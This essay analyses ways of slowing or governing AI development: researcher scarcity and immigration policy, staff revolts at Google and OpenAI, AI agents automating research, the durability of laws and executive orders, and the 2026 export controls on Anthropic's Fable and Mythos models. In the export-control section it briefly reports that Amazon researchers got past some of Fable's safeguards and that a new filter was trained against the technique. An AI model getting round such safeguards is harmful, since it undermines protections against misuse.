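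Replacing AI researchers takes years. A bachelor's degree and a doctorate in computer science together take nine or ten years in the United States, although some leading researchers skipped the doctorate. Many researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

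This scarcity led to extraordinary pay in 2025. The New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, or roughly $6 billion in total. A company with OpenAI's compute budget can still afford almost any individual researcher, since one year of Deitke's package would cover only about 11 hours of the $50 billion in compute spending that OpenAI planned for 2026.

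Before ChatGPT, AI researchers worried more about finding people than about getting chips. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 American AI researchers, two-thirds of them academics. Among respondents, 90% called specialized knowledge or talent very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. But the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it. Frontier developers now use far more than almost anyone in the survey did, so the findings describe the wider field in 2022 better than they describe OpenAI or Anthropic today.

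### What happened when scientists had to move

Some economists have studied historical events that affected certain departments or fields much more than others, because researchers cannot run an experiment that expels scientists from a country at random.

On April 7, 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. Within about a year, German universities had lost roughly 15% of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Some departments lost more than half their scientists and others lost none. Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings just as unevenly.

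*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the dismissal of scientists and the bombing of departments to compare the value of people and buildings. The data cover scientists in German and Austrian departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), and the effect was still present in 1980. Waldinger told Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run." Losing 10% of its buildings reduced a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments had recovered by 1961.

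The damage lasted partly because weakened departments then hired weaker scientists. Working beside good colleagues seems to have mattered less. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger found that scientists who stayed in Germany did not publish less when others in their department left. However, physicists who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive, and chemists about 16.5% less.

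Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared American patents in the fields of chemists who emigrated there with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the study also used the fields of all dismissed chemists, wherever they went, to predict where the gains should appear. The increase remained substantial, and much of it came from inventors who were new to these fields.

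The United States had meanwhile been keeping other scientists out. Immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 set quotas by nationality that sharply cut arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe. The 1924 law exempted many professors, which helped the German émigrés. Moser and San (2020), in *Immigration, Science, and Invention*, estimate that by the 1950s the United States had lost nearly 1,200 scientists because of the quotas. They also found that invention by American scientists fell by about 68% in fields where Eastern and Southern European immigrants had worked before the quotas, relative to other fields, and that the effect lasted into the 1960s. Congress did not abolish the quota system until 1965.

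Immigrant researchers do not always add much to a country's total output. More than 1,000 mathematicians, nearly a tenth of the Soviet total, emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and several hundred settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had concentrated on different subjects from Americans, so Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, could compare Americans who faced many new competitors with those who faced few. Those who faced many published less after 1992 and more often moved to lower-ranked universities. Borjas and Doran found no sign that total American output in mathematics had grown much.

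The likely reason is that universities had a nearly fixed number of mathematics jobs and journals had limited space. Chemists in the 1930s and 1940s, by contrast, could start new lines of work in a growing industry. AI companies are more like that industry, since OpenAI's workforce grew about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025.

These cases suggest that a government can drive scientists away or shut them out within months or a few years, but the damage to its own research can last for decades. Most scientists who leave keep working elsewhere, so expelling AI researchers would slow a country's own AI development, and could do lasting damage to its research, but would be a poor way to slow AI development worldwide.

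It is also uncertain whether people still matter so much more than equipment. In Waldinger's data, losing scientists did four times as much damage as losing buildings, but modern science depends more on expensive machines than science did in the 1930s, according to LSE's summary of Waldinger's work. In Tadepalli's formula for AI research, losing 10% of research labor slows progress by 5.6%, and losing 10% of research compute slows it by 4.6%.

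### The $100,000 visa fee

American companies hire many foreign specialists on H-1B visas. The law caps new visas at 85,000 a year for most employers, who must register for a lottery. Universities and some other research organizations are exempt from the cap. On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for a worker outside the country. It took effect two days later.

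Courts disagreed about whether the fee was legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December, according to National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that had sued, striking down the fee as a tax that Congress had never authorized. The government could keep charging it until July 24, when an appeals court refused to reinstate it during the appeal (dates from University of Michigan's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026)). The fee had lasted about ten months. In September, Trump extended it for another year, even though the government could not collect it (Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026)).

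A government lawyer told a court in Oakland that only about 70 employers had paid the fee, according to The American Bazaar. Employers could avoid it by hiring people already in the United States. Maxine Bayley, an immigration lawyer at Duane Morris, had no clients who paid it, because they recruited H-1B workers from other companies or used other routes.

Registrations for the lottery fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600. The government also began favoring higher-paid workers in that year's lottery, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. There were still about two and a half times as many registrations as visas, and Greenberg Traurig reports that employers had filed enough petitions to fill the cap by July 18. The cap was the binding constraint on most companies' new H-1B hires, so the fee mostly reduced the number of people competing for visas and changed who they were.

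The $100,000 fee had the least effect on the workers AI developers most want. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that the fee applied to about 60% of registrations, but to only 21.5% of those for workers with at least a master's degree and 6.5% of those for former foreign students. In its simulations, employers would pay the fee for 30% to 56% of the workers subject to it.

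*OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) compared companies' certified applications in early 2025 with those in early 2026. Certification is an early step in the H-1B process. The counts below come from Business Today (2026).

| Company | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 59 | +490% |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 | +215% |
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 | +19% |
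| Microsoft | no count given | no count given | −20% |
| Amazon | no count given | no count given | −30% |
| Google | no count given | no count given | −64% |

These applications include transfers and promotions, so many would not have triggered the fee. Even if OpenAI had owed it on all 63 of its applications, the company would have paid $6.3 million, equal to a little over an hour of its planned compute spending. Google's fall also coincided with layoffs. The fee did not stop frontier developers from hiring, though it may have stopped smaller companies and universities from competing for people abroad.

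In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a broader replacement, a $103,265 charge on every petition that counts toward the cap, including those for foreign graduates of American universities. The department expects 85,000 petitions and $8.8 billion in revenue a year. It cites an analysis by Borjas, the economist who studied the Soviet mathematicians, in which demand stays above the cap at that price. If this is right, the fee would mainly tax companies and barely reduce the number of workers who arrive.

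American immigration policy may have a larger effect through students. New international enrollment at American universities fell by 17% in fall 2025, according to the Institute of International Education, and most universities that reported a decline blamed visa problems. A student starting a doctorate that year would reach an AI company around 2031. A new president may have reversed the policy by then, but the students who stayed away will have trained elsewhere or chosen another career.

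### China's efforts to attract and keep researchers

China has recruited scientists from abroad since 2008 through its Thousand Talents program, which offered high salaries and research money. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers enter without a job offer.

American policy has helped these efforts. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated many academics over ties to China, and several prosecutions collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Far fewer of the best AI researchers have left. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and ten had moved to Chinese ones, according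 to the Carnegie Endowment.

The Chinese government also restricts travel abroad. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports. A travel restriction takes effect immediately and costs a government little money, but it gives researchers abroad a reason not to return.

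China depends less on returning scientists than it once did. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. Looser American visa rules might attract some of these people, but tighter ones would do little to slow DeepSeek.

### When staff refuse

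Employees with scarce skills can also block projects at their own companies. In 2017, Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyze drone footage. Most employees learned of this in early 2018. About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 staff signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. In June, about three months after the work became public, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

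The signers were only about 5% of Google's workforce, but their demand was cheap to grant. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million to $15 million, although some managers had hoped for much larger deals later. Google also needed to recruit AI researchers, many of whom disliked military work.

The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, including Palantir, and Maven grew. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after protests against Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons, less than seven years after making it. The Maven protest changed what Google did for several years but did not stop the military from getting the technology.

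OpenAI's staff won a faster victory in November 2023. On Friday, November 17, the nonprofit board that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the firing. Altman was back within five days, and most of the old board left. He was still chief executive in 2026.

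Several things made this threat credible. Microsoft had offered every employee a job, so they would lose little by leaving. Staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Almost everyone signed. In Tadepalli's formula, progress slows by about 3% if 5% of researchers leave and by about 81% if 95% leave, although the second figure is only a rough estimate because the formula was fitted to small changes.

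The letter removed a restraint on the company. The board existed partly to put OpenAI's mission of safe AI ahead of profit, and employees showed that it could not dismiss a popular chief executive against their wishes. A staff campaign to slow AI would lack several of the letter's advantages, because success would reduce the value of employees' own shares and any rival that hired them might be developing AI just as fast. Signing a letter, as employees of frontier developers did in 2026, is also much easier than quitting.

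Staff opinion can change quickly as a company grows. If OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, at least four-fifths of them had joined after the letter. A campaign that wins over today's staff may have to begin again two years later, unless it gets its demands into a contract or a law.

### Whether AI is replacing researchers

Companies may soon depend less on their staff. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, while its chief scientist warned of the dangers, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only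 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

If a researcher did only such tasks and could hand them over instantly, automating 46% of them would let the researcher finish the work 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the results and probably give agents the tasks that suit agents best. It could also be larger, because agents can run many experiments that no one would have had time for. Cotra estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, which is a much bigger effect.

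In Tadepalli's formula, a tenfold increase in research labor speeds up progress only 3.5 times if the compute for experiments stays the same. The agents also need chips to run. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. As agents take over more of the work, the supply of research labor is increasingly limited by compute rather than by the number of researchers.

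How much bargaining power employees lose depends on whether AI can do research independently or only makes each researcher more productive. Suppose that a company's AI systems work independently and supply 90% of its research labor. If 95% of the human researchers left, total labor would fall by 9.5% and progress would slow by only about 5%. But if AI only multiplies what each person can do, the same walkout would slow progress by 81%. OpenAI's results suggest that its agents are somewhere in between, since they finish many short tasks alone but fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours. Employees probably have more bargaining power now than they will have in two years.

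### Training more safety researchers

The number of people working on AI safety has grown quickly from a very low base. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field grew by 40% a year, from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical research doubled from 300 to 600, while the rest worked on matters such as policy. OpenAI's total staff more than doubled each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so safety researchers probably became a smaller share of the people working on advanced AI.

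Training AI safety researchers is cheap by the AI industry's standards. Arb Research, a consultancy, evaluated the part-time program AI Safety Camp and estimated that it costs $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. MATS, a 12-week program that pairs participants with experienced researchers, offers each participant a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, not counting housing and staff costs. About 80% of its earlier graduates work in AI safety, so each one who stays in the field costs at least $34,000. Some of them would have entered the field anyway. If half would have, each additional researcher costs at least $68,000.

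Anthropic's four-month fellowship costs roughly $125,000 per fellow, $65,000 in stipends and $60,000 in compute. At that price, training 1,000 people would cost $125 million, less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in a day. Their salaries would soon exceed the cost of training them.

Money for stipends is therefore not the main limit on growth. Programs need experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, and those are the people AI companies pay most to hire. New graduates also need jobs, but research groups often want someone who can already lead a project. A new training program needs no approval from a government or company and can produce junior researchers within a year. These researchers may keep their skills for a whole career, but an AI company can hire them away from safety work at any time.

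## Laws and executive orders, and how long they last

A law can bind every developer in a country, whatever the companies or their staff want. Some AI rules have taken years to adopt, but one took about a day.

| Measure | Time to adopt | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 39 months | European Parliament, national governments | In force since August 2024, with some parts delayed |
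| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Months of drafting | The president | Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| California's SB 1047 | 8 months | Both chambers, the governor | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 9 months | Both chambers, the governor | In force since January 2026 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | 2 months in Congress | House, Senate, the president | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
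| Trump's Executive Order 14409 | About 2 months | The president | Signed in June 2026 |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | About a day | A few senior officials | The government lifted them after 18 days |

### Slow laws and quick orders

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies to write reports and guidance. It also required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and called for rules on cloud companies with foreign customers. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order, and did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

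The Trump administration kept one result of Biden's policy, the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department had set up within days of the order. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, CAISI researchers were testing the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model.

The European Union's AI Act took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments had to approve it. ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations, so lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for these models in late 2023. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit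 scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU has since delayed parts of the act.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made developers of very expensive models test them for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because it applied only to the largest models.

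Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and exactly a year after the veto he signed the narrower SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026. Governor Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's.

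### Three attempts to override the states

Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal law that replaces them or stops states from enforcing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach the ban to the annual defense bill but lacked enough support. In December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on how courts rule and how much states want the money.

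In the third attempt, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write some existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

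Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law and only then preempt the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains. If Congress accepts this, the state laws will have set the terms of the national law.

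A three-year freeze could last much longer than three years. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation until then, began drafting an order on the most capable models. An early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a nearly final version in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

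Trump privately signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the policy covers. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

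On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Amazon's researchers soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on June 11. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, spent the next day trying to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior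 official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a license. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but CAISI's researchers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

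The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a lot of compute. On June 26 Commerce let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

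Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is a good objection to the controls as a security measure, but they worked well as pressure on Anthropic, which made its promises within three weeks. They probably did little to slow AI development. Their clearest effect on research was that Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use the company's best models for two weeks.

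### How an old power reached a new technology

According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy website, the White House could not lawfully require licenses for AI models without a statute authorizing them, and courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department already had a statute to cite, the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release.

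The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and State Department, discusses why using export controls on Anthropic's models was unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

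The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

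The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which requires only its answers. But engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still do not treat giving someone that program in the United States as an export. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality, although a rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries.

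A legal technology company sued on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, leaving a court little time to test the theory. The power therefore remains available, and its limits are uncertain.

OpenAI soon changed its own plans at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The government finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

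Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that because the framework was unpublished, outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but developers can tell from a public rule whether the government will review their models.

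"Licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI experienced, though an ordinary licensing system also has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. The current arrangement lasts only as long as officials want to use it and companies fear the consequences of refusing. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes it as part of a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. But parts of it could outlast this administration. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the government's new test for dangerous capabilities could be the basis for mandatory rules.

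### Close referendums and their long effects

AI laws are too new to show how long they last, but laws on other subjects provide a record of more than a century. The effect of passing a law is hard to measure because a popular law might have passed a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff dealt with this problem by studying more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the study's abstract.

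Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Here the cutoff was the share of votes that a measure needed to pass, usually 50%, and every measure came within 2.5 percentage points of it. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote probably has about as much support as one that gets 49.5%. If many more of the narrow winners are in force decades later, passing the measure is the likely reason:

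effect of passing = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

After 100 years, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed at first but passed later. Most of these later successes came within the first few decades. Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. By one estimate, this effect has a half-life of about 50 years. Charities that fund political campaigns had often assumed that a victory gained them only about five years.

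The 40-point figure understates the possible effect of a successful campaign if nobody else would have proposed the policy. When a referendum narrowly fails, its supporters often try again, which reduces the measured difference between winning and losing. Freitas-Groff estimates the effect would be around 60 points without these later attempts.

Towns often vote again on land conservation after a measure fails. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (2023) found that towns where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more such votes, and passed about 0.28 more, than towns where one barely passed. Later votes therefore made up for a little over a quarter of those defeats.

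### Why policies stay in place

Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Measures tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. Freitas-Groff found little evidence that living with a policy made voters like it.

For the same reason, failed measures often go decades without becoming law, even when many voters would support them. A small group can therefore have a large effect by putting a neglected proposal on the ballot.

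Several checks support the main result. Policies with large effects on state budgets lasted about as long as minor ones, and results were similar across policy topics. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. State legislation, acts of Congress and referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern, though the samples were smaller and covered shorter periods.

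The effect was weaker for measures that affected many people directly or had a lot of news coverage before the campaign. Policies that politicians can easily adjust, such as tax rates, also seemed to persist less. In Congress, a failed proposal often passed later in a weaker form. California's SB 1047 fits this pattern, since SB 53 followed it within a year.

The study provides less evidence about measures with overwhelming support. In simulations, the effect of passing a measure was about a quarter smaller after 100 years when more than 55% of voters supported it, because such measures were more likely to pass eventually anyway.

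### What happens to presidents' orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) notes that research on presidents' power to make policy alone has largely neglected how easily their successors can change those policies. Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, about 74% had never been formally revoked by a later order.

Executive orders can look more durable than they are because they stay on the books after they stop having any effect. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Some had presumably had no effect for decades.

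An order is harder to undo if it has already changed something physical or moved people or property. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that sold land, moved offices or assigned staff and other government assets to a purpose, compared with 30% of other orders. In 2015 President Barack Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police, including tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but much of the equipment was already gone, including vehicles in Michigan that the National Guard had used for target practice.

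By contrast, a new president has little to dismantle when reversing a rule about which foreign organizations may receive aid. Reagan banned aid to groups that provide abortions abroad, and every president since then who took over from the other party has reversed the policy.

Judging by historical rates, Biden's AI order would probably survive. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. If a new president came from the other party, the chance rose by about 4.5 percentage points, to roughly 15%. Biden also signed the order while Republicans controlled the House, and orders signed under divided government have tended to last slightly longer.

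Trump revoked it within hours anyway. One case does not disprove a 15% estimate, but two things suggest the estimate was too low. Trump had campaigned against this order, and candidates do not campaign against most orders. Presidents may also be revoking more orders than they used to. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day back in office. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009.

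The order's contents also help explain what survived. A signature was enough to end its reporting duties, because companies only had to stop sending reports. The AI Safety Institute had staff, expertise and working relationships with developers, which the new administration found useful. Part of the policy returned 16 months later, when Trump signed an order on testing models before release. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's requirements for companies small compared with what Trump's administration has since put together.

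### When a law survives and stops mattering

The referendum results apply only partly to AI. Their main cause is that interest in most ballot measures fades after the vote, whereas interest in AI has been growing as the technology affects more people. The companies that AI laws restrict also have much more money at stake each year. AI rules contain many details that lawmakers can weaken without repeal, including deadlines, fines and the compute thresholds that determine which models are covered. State AI laws also risk federal preemption.

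Some less prominent measures, such as funding for a testing institute or protection for employees who report safety problems, may last as long as Freitas-Groff's results suggest, because few voters will campaign for or against them.

Political survival also matters less when the technology changes quickly. A law with a half-life of 50 years loses about 1.4% of its expected effect each year, so in total it would deliver about 72 times its first-year effect. If AI progress also makes 30% of the law's remaining effect irrelevant every year, the total falls to 1/(1 − 0.986 × 0.70), or about 3.2 times the first-year effect. Removing all risk of repeal would raise this to just 3.3, while halving the rate at which the law becomes outdated, to 15%, would raise it to about 6.2. The 30% is invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a law goes out of date much faster than politicians are likely to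 repeal it.

The EU AI Act already has this problem in its rules on reporting serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. Nothing physical broke and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, so that definition would not require a report. The Commission has tried to fill this gap for general-purpose models through guidelines, which it can issue without amending the act.

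Lawmakers can plan for this by putting the basic duty in a statute and letting an agency update the details. Congress could also exempt the agency from some of the usual steps in writing rules, since a year of notice and comment is a long time in AI. But an agency that can tighten rules quickly can usually loosen them quickly too. For example, under a president who opposes regulation, it could raise a threshold until the rule covered nobody.

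The export control statute is an extreme example of such flexibility. It was broad enough that officials could apply it in a day to a technology that barely existed when Congress passed it. It also let them act in secret against a company the administration was already fighting in court. Conner wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but with public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Each check would make the power slower to use, but would give a company and its customers more reason to trust it. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic itself asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

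## Scientific moratoria on recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work without waiting for a law. They relied on norms, which are shared expectations about what a respectable member of the field does. Stating a norm is easy, but whether it holds depends on what researchers could gain by breaking it and whether anyone would find out.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

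Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in human intestines. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) is an account of these events by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

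Two years later, persuading one laboratory was no longer enough, because others already had an enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources. Herbert Boyer described the enzyme at a conference in June 1973. The participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy turned to Berg.

Berg and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. In a letter published that July, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside cells. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

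About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide what should follow the moratorium. They disagreed about most of the details. James Watson, who had helped start the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how government might take over making the rules. This made the scientists more eager to settle the matter themselves. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. The statement let most work resume with safeguards matched to the risk, and kept some experiments off limits.

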